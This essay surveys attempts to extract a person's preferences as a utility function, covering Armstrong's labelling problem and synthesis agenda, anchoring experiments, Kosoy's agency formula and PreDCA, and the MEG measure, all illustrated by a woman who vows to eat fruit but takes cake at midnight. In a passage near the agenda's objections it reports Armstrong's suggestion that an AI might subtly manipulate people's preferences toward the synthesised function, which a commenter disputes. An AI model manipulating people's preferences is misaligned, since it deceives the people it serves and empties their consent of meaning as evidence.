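Engineers who know only a system's behaviour choose a simple model of its workings that suits their purpose. Someone with a record of the brain could skip this step, but Armstrong thinks the next step, labelling the parts, is harder. An agent might have two modules that both receive observations and both feed a third module, which picks the actions. We would like to call one "beliefs" and the other "preferences", but the diagram would be just as correct with the labels swapped. Armstrong labelled one module "Tuna" to show that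 the wiring doesn't rule out any label.

Choosing the simplest labelling makes matters worse. We could shrink the belief and preference modules to bare wires and call everything else the action selector. This takes fewer words than a sensible labelling because we don't have to specify the boundaries between modules. But it describes a woman who wants nothing and acts by reflex, one of the absurd accounts that simplicity favoured when behaviour was the only evidence.

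Another commenter thought Armstrong had this backwards, since programs with well-chosen modules are usually shorter than programs without them. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends after the first period, the easiest way to describe what happens next is that each team still wants to score but now shoots at the other goal. Armstrong replied that the modules that make a description shortest are unlikely to be the ones that separate preferences from everything else. He allowed that they might be, and said people should investigate this empirically.

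Armstrong himself proposes putting more content into the labels. We might require that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, which would let us tell the two modules apart. For humans, we could add that a red face and shouting mean anger, or that sudden changes in what people want tend to accompany personal crises. Armstrong calls these structural assumptions. They extend normative assumptions to beliefs and other parts of the mind, and somebody has to supply them because observation reveals only the white box. (June Ku has proposed a more systematic way to assign the labels, based on the brain's causal structure.) Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few such assumptions let an algorithm sort a brain into sensible parts, and a pessimistic one in which values, beliefs and biases are so tangled that even a long list of examples doesn't separate them.

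The assumption about slow change doesn't help with the cake example. If the woman goes through the same cycle every day, both her craving at midnight and her resolve at noon recur daily, so both qualify as preferences.

### Preferences as an onlooker's summary

The commenter who described the renamed source code also doubted that the code contains preferences to label. A robot might contain quantities $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, while its preferences are $f(a, b, c, d)$ for some function $f$ that only the people watching the robot compute. Similarly, a chair's centre of gravity depends on all its parts and helps predict when the chair will tip over, but nobody would find it by taking the chair apart.

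Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, but thought they might turn out to be a natural one once people had put some effort into defining them. The objection doesn't make extraction impossible, since physicists can calculate centres of gravity, but they have an agreed formula for doing so and nobody has one for $f$.

### The alien who studies humans

In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong imagined an alien called aAlice who comes to study humans. Members of her species are sincere when they speak in public under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. She finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and then go out of their way to serve them, which fits the praise better than the mockery.

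Humans would find it hard to correct her. If someone takes her aside and calmly explains the mistake, she discounts the explanation because it is private and calm. If someone shouts the explanation in a crowd, other people are shouting other things, and the outburst looks staged. She may also predict human behaviour better than humans do.

Rohin Shah questioned whether any theory of mind, the understanding that lets one mind attribute beliefs and wishes to another, is unlearnable for a clever enough observer. The story mostly supports the weak claim that a smart observer with a lot of data might not learn one in a reasonable time. The comments turned to the strong claim that even unlimited time and perfect rationality would not be enough.

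One reader proposed simulating Armstrong and recording his reaction to every situation. Armstrong replied that a perfect predictive model of him would not reveal his preferences. The reader asked whether this still held if the simulation included every particle in his brain, and Armstrong said yes. He wrote that a system's preferences are "an interpretation of that system, not a fact about that system".

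This puzzled the reader, who knew his own preferences and concluded that a perfect simulation of his brain must contain them somewhere. Armstrong answered that people infer their own and others' preferences using a shared theory of mind, and that an AI would need this theory too. Someone would have to write it down or point to where it is in the brain. Access to the brain would make this easier, because one could say "this is a pleasure centre" and use fewer labels, but some would still be needed. The reader then granted that his idea "only pushes the problem back", since someone would still have to specify which part of the simulated brain feels as though it has values, which is a similar problem.

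He may have conceded too much. Armstrong had cited the theorem about policies, which can't establish anything about particles. Armstrong's claim about brains rests on the labelling argument, which shows that simple diagrams allow absurd labels. Nobody has shown how many absurd labellings of a whole human brain would remain after a few modest assumptions. Armstrong wrote that it is unclear whether the missing assumptions are few and trivial or numerous and subtle. Even if the reader's method worked, though, it would give two answers for the woman, because the part of her that feels as though it has values presumably wants fruit at noon and cake at midnight.

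### From thoughts to partial preferences

"Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function" (2019) is Armstrong's fullest plan for supplying the assumptions. The goal is a function $U_H$ that adequately summarises what a person $H$ wants at a time $t$. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode on the agenda, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI does most of the inferring, and people build in the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis. Armstrong gave the plan at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

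The procedure starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons that someone makes inside a mental model, usually between two situations that differ in only one respect. Armstrong's examples include "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of muggers. Because these comparisons take place inside the brain, the theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to them. But Armstrong acknowledges that calling them preferences is a choice, writing that "the universe does not compel us".

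The AI then has to work out what each mental model is about. Armstrong would treat this as a prediction problem. If activity in some group of neurons reliably tracks how much money a person has, that group can stand for "rich". The designer has to decide which combinations of neurons are allowed, because with enough freedom one can construct a combination that happens to track almost anything.

People have only a few mental models in mind at any moment, so most of their partial preferences will appear only when someone asks. But a long or leading question can create a preference that wasn't there before, so Armstrong restricts the procedure to one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that leave the person close to their normal state of mind. These include "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not a lengthy description that might sway the answer. Even with a simulator,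 somebody would have to choose the questions and decide how short they must be.

Armstrong would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because familiar concepts may break down there. He acknowledges that if the person feels completely certain of such an answer, the penalty comes from the procedure rather than from the person.

Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends each group so that it can compare any two possible worlds. A fear of muggers might become a general dislike of pain, violence and theft. Some concepts don't extend well. For a preference for "natural" products, Armstrong would use what people associate with the word, such as "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting". This would leave out part of the preference of someone who simply liked natural things.

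The procedure does handle plain mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect this to make them happy and respected, the AI keeps the wish for happiness and respect but drops the wish to date that person. It would ignore the cake taken in the dark for the same reason.

### Weights, and an experiment with social security numbers

Every partial preference also needs a weight, which represents how strongly the person holds it. In the simplest version, the AI puts the extended preferences $u_i$ on a common scale and adds them up:

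$$U_H(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x).$$

Armstrong expects most contradictions to end in compromise at this point. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent online games. But calculating the sum requires knowing how much more one thing matters than another, and people are bad at judging this even when they can easily rank things.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. A random device decided which answer would count, so a student could end up buying one of the products. Students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others.

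| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

An irrelevant number strongly influenced how much the students valued each product, but it hardly changed their ranking. More than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

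Unfamiliarity with the products doesn't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second tone, then asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. Everyone had just heard the tone, but those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents.

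Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis later repeated the manipulation in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found only very weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary goods, so the original numbers may be somewhat high. Even a moderate effect would matter to a procedure that adds up weights. Suppose the woman priced her vow as those students priced the keyboard, at $16 after seeing a low number and $56 after seeing a high one, and always priced her craving at $30. An AI would buy cake if it asked her after she saw the low number, and fruit if it asked after the high one. A simulator would let someone ask her both ways, but they would then have to choose between the answers or average them.

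Circular preferences also need a rule. *Toy model piece 1*, a follow-up to the agenda, gives the example of someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Armstrong treats constructing a single function as finding a good approximation to noisy data. If the woman prefers fruit to cake by 3 units, cake to cheese by 1 and cheese to fruit by 1, the function with the smallest total squared error gives fruit ⅔, cheese 0 and cake −⅔. This function ranks cheese above cake, although she prefers cake whenever she compares the two. Another fitting rule could rank the three foods differently.

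### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they should prefer, such as wanting to be more generous or less biased. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences and uses them to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. They don't automatically override other preferences, so a vague wish to live by some formal standard doesn't have to outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

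Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want simple principles to count for more, for example. The AI first combines these meta-preferences by the standard method, even those against using it, and then uses the result to adjust how it combines everything else. Armstrong has no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves, such as a simple rule that all simple rules should count for less. The designers may check the finished function against a few broad criteria of their own, which gives them another chance to substitute their judgement for the person's.

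### How much the vow weighs

Suppose the woman's craving for cake has a weight of 3 and her vow has a weight of $w$. The AI buys cake if $w$ is less than 3 and fruit if it is more. Now suppose $w$ is 2, but she also wishes to be someone who keeps her vows. If this meta-preference raises the vow's weight by half, the two options tie, and if it doubles the weight, fruit wins. Armstrong doesn't say how large the increase should be. Neurons that respond to an option's value might help to measure how strongly she feels about the vow, but not how much her wish to keep it should increase its weight.

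The choice of $t$ also matters, because she would stand by the vow at noon but not at midnight. Armstrong suggests that averaging over a period may make sense, but notes that a short period gives passing urges too much influence and a long one leaves room for drift and manipulation.

Even with the weights settled, the method of combining preferences can reverse the result. Armstrong suggests combining identity preferences, which concern what sort of person someone is, with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum, because they seem more fragile than preferences about the world. A high score on one then can't easily make up for a low score on another. Suppose the woman wants to be someone who keeps her word and someone who enjoys life. Fruit scores 5 and 3 on these, and cake scores 2 and 7. Cake wins by 9 to 8 if we add the scores, but fruit wins by 3 to 2 if we take the lower score of each pair.

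Armstrong knew that the procedure had many free choices of this kind, but he hoped that every reasonable version would avoid disaster. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people would reject total loneliness, and if this is obvious to us, it should be obvious to a very intelligent AI trying to approximate $U_H$.

A commenter objected that the AI's intelligence doesn't guarantee that a synthesis program is right if people wrote the program separately. Armstrong replied that his argument was about approximation, and that a smart AI given a good definition of $U_H$ could approximate it without making mistakes that humans would recognise. When asked how anyone could be confident in the definition, he pointed to the rest of the agenda and said that more research was needed. His argument is fairly persuasive about loneliness,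 where nearly all of a person's preferences agree, but less so where they are evenly balanced, as with the cake.

### Objections and replies

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher who was sympathetic to the agenda, thought it relied too much on parts that humans had designed and could understand. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing such parts by hand, and larger models with more computing power then did better without them. Steiner compared the agenda to a blueprint for a dam by someone who hadn't yet studied steel and water. He suspected most of the difficulty was hidden in extracting partial preferences and the mental models behind them. He also distrusted the use of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them.

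Steiner's most specific worry, which applies directly to the simulator, is that an AI trained purely to predict may never form the concepts in which people state their values. Human values appear only at a level of description above biology and below population statistics, but the AI will move towards lower levels, where prediction is more accurate. "Healthy", for example, can mean a general condition or a particular state of one's organs. Today the two meanings lead to much the same choices, but they would lead to different choices about whether to become a cyborg. A commenter replied that human brains also encode concepts differently from one another, yet people still learn the values of foreigners when they make an honest effort. Steiner accepted this for everyday cases, but thought that people who agree about daily life can disagree widely about unfamiliar ones.

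Another comment, about the foundations of the agenda, was that $U_H$ exists in the AI's model of the human rather than in the human. On this view, once designers have chosen a procedure and a model, there are no "actual preferences" left for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he wrote of synthesising the function instead of learning it. He had argued for much the same view against Kosoy in 2014, and he now thought it dangerous to assume that there was a true $U_H$ to discover.

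The person could still check the result by saying whether they recognise themselves in it. Armstrong expected that people told by a machine what they really prefer would almost inevitably say no, and suggested involving them in the construction. He also said that, if $U_H$ seemed safe, designers might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences" towards it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change their function when they disagreed with it, and warned that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. Manipulating people would also make their agreement worthless as evidence that the function was right.

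### What became of the agenda

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong then applied the procedure to an imaginary agent with contradictory preferences. Working through the example made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. By 2022 he was at a company called Aligned AI, working on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where its old definition no longer works. In one test, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When it then meets a smiling face labelled "sad", it should produce both possible readings of its goal instead of settling on one.

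The labelling problem also arises in Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation. In an interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he discussed pictures that contain a face and a word, and said that treating them as having just those two features is a human judgement about what is important. He also said that there is no "true essence of human value" to reach. He listed two approaches among the methods still to be tested, one that starts from ordinary values and fits them to meta-preferences, and another that starts from meta-preferences and fits ordinary values to them. He didn't know which would work better.

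Armstrong did suggest combining rival extensions of someone's values cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms, which favours outcomes that are tolerable under every extension. For the woman, this might mean half a portion of fruit and half a slice of cake. But half a slice still breaks a vow not to eat cake, and he told AXRP that the method doesn't really work for values that are strictly opposed.

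*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a utility function is the right thing to build. It argues that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, and that utility functions don't allow for the possibility that some values have no common scale. If keeping a promise and enjoying a cake have no common scale, no choice of $w$ is correct, however well someone measures the brain.

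The source of the labels has changed more. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that in 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether AI would ever understand human values. Large language models have since learned from a great deal of text in which people describe one another's beliefs, wishes and lapses. Designers could now ask such a model for many of the structural assumptions that Armstrong expected people to supply by hand. The model would probably label eating the midnight cake as breaking a vow, but the people who wrote its training text disagree about how much such a vow should count.

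## Choosing the goal that the brain pursues best

Armstrong's plan relies on people to supply labels, questions and weights that suit human minds, whereas Kosoy wanted a formula that would work on any agent. The formula she sketched in the 2014 exchange assigns an agent the utility function at which it most reliably outperforms random agents. Deep Blue would be better at winning than almost any random chess program but worse than most at losing its queen, so the formula would favor winning as its goal.

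The sketch doesn't exclude functions like the one in Armstrong's joke about the left foot, because no other agent can outperform you at doing exactly what you do. By the same reasoning, a table would count as excellent at being that table. In 2022 Kosoy presented the PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) protocol, which includes a version of the formula that penalises complicated functions.

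### The agency score

The core of the formula is a number that measures how well an agent $G$ serves a utility function $U$:

$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*)\,\big].$$

- $G$ is a program together with the boundary across which its inputs and outputs pass. For a person, the boundary would be roughly the edge of the skull.
- $\lceil G \rceil$ is the boundary alone, with the program taken out.
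- $G^*$ is the policy that the program actually carries out.
- $\pi$ is a random policy, drawn from a probability distribution $\xi$.
- $U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi)$ is how good the world would be, according to $U$, if policy $\pi$ were running inside the boundary.

The probability in the formula is therefore the chance that a random policy would do at least as well as the agent's own. The logarithm converts this to bits, so an agency score of 10 means about one random policy in a thousand does at least as well.

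Kosoy then gives each utility function a probability:

$$\Pr[U] \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*)\,\big]} \;=\; 2^{\,g(G \mid U) - K(U)}.$$

The goal is chosen by its net score, $g(G \mid U) - K(U)$, where $K(U)$ is the description length of $U$. The table's net score is near zero because specifying that exact table takes about as many bits as the table gains by matching the specification. Kosoy also uses the net score to measure how much a program resembles an agent.

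### Two meals

The woman with the cake is a good test case. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Kosoy. Suppose she chooses between fruit and cake at noon and again at midnight. That gives four possible policies, which we treat as equally likely for now. Her actual policy is to take fruit at noon and cake at midnight.

| Utility function | Policies that do at least as well | Agency score |
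|---|---|---|
| The more cake, the better | 3 of 4 | 0.42 bits |
| The more fruit, the better | 3 of 4 | 0.42 bits |
| Exactly fruit at noon and cake at midnight | 1 of 4 | 2 bits |

The fruit and cake goals tie. A utility function that rewards exactly what she did beats both, unless describing it takes over 1.58 bits more. If that function wins, then on this evidence she is perfectly rational and never wanted to keep her vow.

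### A hundred meals

Two choices are very little evidence, so let her make 100. She takes fruit 90 times, and the ten cakes fall in no obvious pattern. There are $2^{100}$ possible policies, and about 19 trillion of them include at least 90 fruits. The function "more fruit is better" therefore earns

$$100 - \log_2(1.94 \times 10^{13}) \approx 55.9 \text{ bits}.$$

Only one policy matches her choices exactly, so the function that rewards only this exact pattern scores the full 100 bits. But its description must include a list of the ten exceptions. There are about 17 trillion ways to place them, so the list takes about 44 bits, which reduces the score to about 56 bits.

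The explanations "she wants fruit and slipped ten times" and "she wanted exactly these ninety fruits and ten cakes" score almost the same. Describing the second utility function takes a few more bits because the description must include the number of exceptions, ten, but switching programming languages can easily change a description's length by more than that.

The near tie would arise with any number in place of 90. For any function $U$, we can rank all the policies by how well they serve it and describe the woman's behaviour as "the policy in place $n$ on this list". A function that demands exactly that policy scores $\log_2 n$ bits more than $U$, but writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If all policies are equally likely, no goal can beat the exact-pattern function by more than a few bits.

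"More cake is better" scores close to zero because almost every random policy includes at least ten cakes, and fruit beats it by odds of more than $10^{16}$ to one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't exclude any reward function. Kosoy's formula can exclude some because it makes the normative assumption that agents are better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the account in which the woman wants the opposite of everything she does. The account in which she wants nothing gets no credit either, since every policy serves it equally well, but the account in which she makes no mistakes remains.

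Having a simulator makes this worse. Her ten choices of cake look random to an onlooker, but the simulator predicts every one, so a program about as long as the brain record can list all the lapses she would ever have. If the record is $B$ bits long and she faces $n$ choices between fruit and cake, the exact-pattern function scores about $n - B$ bits, while a function that values fruit scores about $0.53n$. The exact-pattern function scores higher once $n$ is a little over twice $B$, and a complete policy covers so many possible situations that $n$ would easily exceed this. A commenter on PreDCA raised a version of this problem, suggesting that the formula would assign him a utility function equal to 1 if he acted exactly as his brain would and 0 otherwise.

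Regular mistakes are an even bigger problem. Suppose the woman faces 50 noons and 50 midnights, and always takes fruit at noon and cake at midnight. Wanting fruit and wanting cake each score 0.9 bits. Wanting the exact pattern scores 100 bits, and this time a short rule can describe it. The formula would assign a probability of almost 1 to her wanting cake at midnight. Psychologists use "bias" to mean a regular mistake, so biases are the mistakes that the formula would most readily classify as preferences.

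### Favouring simple policies

The repair suggested in the comments on PreDCA was to draw policies from a simplicity prior instead of treating them all as equally likely. Kosoy and Appel also recommend a simplicity prior for $\xi$ in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The commenter who defended the repair argued that a simple goal would then score almost as well as the exact pattern, because any policy that served the goal better than the agent's own would be too complicated to get much weight.

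In the fruit example this is false, because the policy that serves the goal best is also one of the simplest. Suppose that the policy "always take fruit" and the utility functions "more fruit is better" and "more cake is better" each take 5 bits to write. Listing the ten exceptions adds 44 bits to either a policy or a utility function. A policy of $k$ bits has a prior probability of $2^{-k}$.

| Utility function | Description length | Net score, all policies equally likely | Net score, simple policies favoured |
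|---|---|---|---|
| More fruit is better | 5 | 50.9 | at most 0 |
| Exactly this pattern | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| More cake is better | 5 | −5 | between −5 and 0 |

At least one random policy in 32 now takes fruit every time, so the woman's 90 fruits are no longer unusual, and wanting fruit earns at most 5 bits. The exact pattern earns 49 bits but has a penalty of 49. The repair has removed the exact-pattern function's large net score, along with nearly all the evidence that she prefers fruit to cake. The same thing happens when she alternates between noon and midnight, because her policy is a short rule and following it is very weak evidence of what she wants.

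In a finite problem, no goal can get a net score above a small constant if the score ignores running time. This is because, for any goal, the policy "search through everything you could do and pick whatever serves the goal best" has a description only slightly longer than the goal's, and it always does at least as well as the agent.

Kosoy's definition of intelligence also has parameters for computing resources, which could fix the formula. An exhaustive search of chess would take far too long, so a prior that penalises slow policies would practically exclude it. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and probably no program nearly that short plays as well as Deep Blue in the time allowed. The formula would then give the right answer for Deep Blue, Kosoy's favourite example. The goal of winning would get a high net score, while the utility function that demands Deep Blue's exact moves,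 including its blunders, would get about zero.

It can do this because winning at chess is difficult. Choosing between fruit and cake is easy, so any evidence about the woman's goal would have to come from harder things she does for either one, such as hiding the cake from herself at noon or crossing town to buy some at midnight. If she does both with equal ingenuity, we still can't tell which goal to choose.

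### A related measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues at Imperial College London, Oxford and Google DeepMind have developed a similar measure that doesn't use description lengths, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Their NeurIPS paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

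To calculate it, they take a utility function and consider every level of competence at which an agent could pursue it. For each level, they find the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that much utility. In a single decision, this is the noisily rational agent from inverse reinforcement learning, with $\beta$ setting its reliability. MEG is the amount by which the best of these policies beats a blind guess at predicting what the system does:

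$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{m}\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's policy, $d$ is its action in situation $s$, and $m$ is the number of actions available.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the best-fitting $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The model's predictions of the mouse's moves then have an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a 50/50 guess, so the mouse has a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. Doubling the value of the cheese changes neither MEG. A system has a MEG of zero for anything it can't affect.

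By the same method, the woman who takes fruit 90 times in 100 has a MEG of about 53 bits for fruit, close to the 55.9 that Kosoy's formula gives when all policies are equally likely. But her MEG for cake is also about 53 bits, because an agent that reliably avoids something is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the measure negative when the agent does worse than chance.

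When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest value found across some class of candidate functions, or across all functions of some chosen variables. The choice of class or variables can determine the result. Suppose again that the woman always takes fruit at noon and cake at midnight. Her MEG is zero if the only chosen variable is what she eats, but as high as it can be if the variables also include when she eats. An analyst can't use MEG to determine whether the time of day belongs in her utility function.

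MEG also doesn't reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome. They consider this an advantage, because an observer can detect an agent's long-term goals without waiting years for the results. But it is a problem for extraction. If the woman's meals affect her health only through the vitamins she absorbs, she will seem to want vitamins at least as much as health, and an AI that maximised her vitamins could make her very ill.

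One advantage of MEG is that people can calculate it. For problems with a manageable number of situations, the algorithm in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adjusts $\beta$ step by step until the predictions stop improving. The accuracy curve has only one peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower one. The experiments so far have been small, although the paper suggests that neural networks might extend the method to larger problems. MEG's aim is also more modest than Kosoy's, since it measures how far a system can be seen as pursuing a goal and leaves identifying the goal to inverse reinforcement learning.

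### How PreDCA finds its user

Someone with a brain record could give it to the AI and apply Kosoy's formula directly. Kosoy thought that making alignment wait for whole brain emulation was far too risky, so in PreDCA the AI has to find its user in the world by itself.

The AI first works out which programs the world is running. For each program, it checks whether the world would look different if the program gave a different output. Suppose a program tests whether some enormous number is prime. If changing the answer would change what appears on a screen somewhere, then something in the world is running the test. A person's brain also counts as running a program, but many different programs could produce the same behaviour, so the AI picks the one with the highest net score.

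Next, the AI looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. These include the programmer who switched it on and the programmer's parents. To find the user among them, the AI measures how tightly each precursor is linked to it by cause and effect. The user is linked more tightly than the programmer's parents because the user sees every symbol the AI displays and responds within seconds.

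Kosoy's definition of a precursor has a technical problem. If the AI is certain that the programmer built it, supposing that the programmer didn't contradicts its beliefs, and her mathematics doesn't allow for that contradiction. She suggested that the AI could also consider vaguer versions of its beliefs that leave the question open.

The AI then uses the user's utility function as it was just before the AI existed. This settles which date to use. It also means that, unlike an AI that served the user's current wishes, this one can't make its job easier by persuading the woman to want something easier to satisfy. But choosing a date doesn't resolve the conflict over the cake. The program in her head at noon already determines what she will do at midnight, so both sides of the conflict would remain if the AI started at a different hour.

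Kosoy also considered the danger that a powerful AI might take seriously the idea that it is living in a simulation run by someone who hopes to influence it. That person would then be a precursor, and the AI might serve them. In the original protocol, the AI classified its precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant, using their agency scores, their computing power and perhaps a rough model of the human brain. It rejected any hypothesis about the world that contained a malign precursor. Kosoy admitted that she had no concrete plan for building this classifier. She later decided that the classifier was unnecessary and that the AI could instead reject any hypothesis without exactly one agent linked closely enough to the AI.

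### What a physicalist can want

PreDCA depends on a precise account of what it means for the physical world to run a program, which Kosoy and Appel developed as part of infra-Bayesian physicalism. Standard theories of ideal agents separate the agent from the world, but a physicalist agent is part of the world it reasons about and has to work out where it is. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent may hold a set of probability distributions when it doesn't know enough to choose one. The theory's central mathematical tool, the bridge transform, takes a hypothesis about physics and computation and returns what can be learned from the physical world about the outputs of programs.

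Utility functions in this theory assign value to computations instead of physical objects. If someone wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of whatever physics defines a diamond. This helps meet the requirement that a utility function rank outcomes in the world, because the woman's function can still refer to cake when the AI describes her kitchen in terms of quantum fields.

The theory may also capture more of a mind than its behaviour. Kosoy noted that the simplest version of her agency score depends only on the policy. The physicalist version also depends on how the agent uses a computer to think, which in her view captures something like its conscious thoughts. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't cover evidence of that kind, though the labelling problem might still apply to it.

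The bridge transform can establish that the world is running a certain program, but never that it isn't, because a closer look might always reveal the program running at a smaller scale. Because of this limitation, an agent in this theory can't consider the world worse for having an extra computation in it. A selfish agent must consider death the worst possible outcome and welcome extra copies of itself.

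Kosoy and Appel call this odd and accept that people seem to have preferences that break the rule, since we can imagine worlds worse than nothing. They favour the explanation that humans aren't perfect physicalists, because there was no evolutionary pressure for us to be. They also consider that something may be wrong with the theory, or that we should accept its strange consequences. This is a serious defect for extraction, because most people would prefer a world without a torture chamber to the same world with one, and a function of this type can't represent that preference.

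Martín Soto, who wrote a critique of PreDCA, thought these problems were fundamental. He argued that the test for whether a program is running actually detects whether the world has information about the program's output. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms, another searches for a proof that there isn't one, and exactly one of them must succeed. A computer that runs only the first program also reveals the result of the second, so the AI would conclude that both are running.

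Soto then raised a stranger case, in which a simulated human receives an electric shock if the axioms are contradictory, and asked whether a bare search for contradictions would count as a person in pain. Kosoy replied that a simulated human also produces many other outputs, and an ordinary proof search contains no information about those. This is a good answer for brains because they do much more than react to pain.

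Soto also worried that human biases might be too numerous and systematic for even a very capable theory to separate them from values, and the example of the alternating meals supports him. He objected, too, that the AI would lock in present preferences permanently. Kosoy didn't consider this a meaningful concern, because if the user wants future people to make their own decisions, the user's utility function will include that. Her reply works if the formula recovers the right function, which Soto doubted.

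### Rival formulas and quarrelling committees

Kosoy expected the details of her formula not to matter much. She answered the complaint that many rival operators exist by saying that all "non-contrived" ways of extracting utility functions should produce similar functions. She compared this to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that depends on a choice of programming language but gives similar results for every reasonable choice. The fruit example gives some reason to doubt her answer. Neither treating all policies as equally likely nor favouring simple ones is contrived, but the first makes fruit an overwhelming favourite over cake, while the second leaves them within five bits of each other.

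Christiano tested the idea on a committee. He asked Kosoy whether a committee's real goal was whatever preferences it satisfied most effectively. It seemed to him that the right answer should come from some kind of bargain among the members. Kosoy replied that if the members cooperate efficiently, so that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, their decisions maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions,

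$$c_1 u_1 + c_2 u_2 + \dots + c_n u_n,$$

and her method would recover approximately this sum. She conceded that a bargain over the committee's own options may not remain a fair bargain once a superintelligent AI has many more options, and she wasn't sure how serious a flaw that was.

Christiano answered that almost no real committee is so efficient, and that assuming efficiency avoids the difficulty. The woman is an example if we treat her as a committee of two, since she throws the cake away at noon and buys another at midnight. Both selves would have been better off keeping the first cake and the money, so her behaviour doesn't maximise any weighted sum of their wishes. Christiano thought the only way to find the right compromise was to work out what the committee would decide after reflection, which would mean predicting the reflection itself.

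Kosoy thought her method could recover the results of reflection without simulating it. She treats irrationality as a shortage of thinking time combined with mistaken beliefs about what follows from what. In her example, a person is 90% sure that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine, and then sees a controlled trial that favours conventional medicine. The person takes the homeopathic pill if they have no time to think, but may take the conventional one if they have time to see what the trial implies. Both choices fit a single utility function, in which the person wants whichever pill works. An AI that pursued this goal and knew the facts would choose the conventional pill, even if the person usually doesn't.

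This is probably the best argument for Kosoy's approach, and it works for many ordinary errors, where the person is mistaken about facts or logic. But the woman at midnight knows everything about cake that she knew at noon, and more time to think might only help her justify eating it.

### Wants that pass for reflective ones

A commenter on PreDCA thought it recovers what people want now, when it should recover what they would want if they were wiser. He compared a utility function that values happiness as measured by certain chemicals in the brain with one that values happiness as a wiser person would understand it, and which assigns no value to brains kept blissful in vats. Ordinary people's behaviour serves both about equally well, but the chemical version is simpler to describe. If it is 20 bits shorter, Kosoy's formula gives it about a million times as much weight.

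A complete policy includes how people would respond if offered the vat, and many would refuse. But the score weights situations by how likely they are, and this offer has been rare so far. The two functions would diverge only after a powerful AI made vats possible, when it would be too late to collect the evidence.

Kosoy addressed a similar question with an example about aliens called Zerg. They hold red cubes sacred and blue eggs abhorrent, and they disagree about blue cubes. If they would conclude, given enough time, that blue cubes are sacred too, Kosoy thought an AI should already value blue cubes on their behalf. Her method is supposed to infer this from the rules the Zerg implicitly use when they argue. It isn't clear that the published formula does so, since it scores goals with shorter descriptions higher, and "red cubes" is shorter than a description of where a long argument about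 cubes would end.

### Can anyone calculate it?

No program can calculate description length for every object, so no AI could apply the formula exactly. PreDCA's defenders answer, as Kosoy did in 2014, that the AI can work with estimates and improve them.

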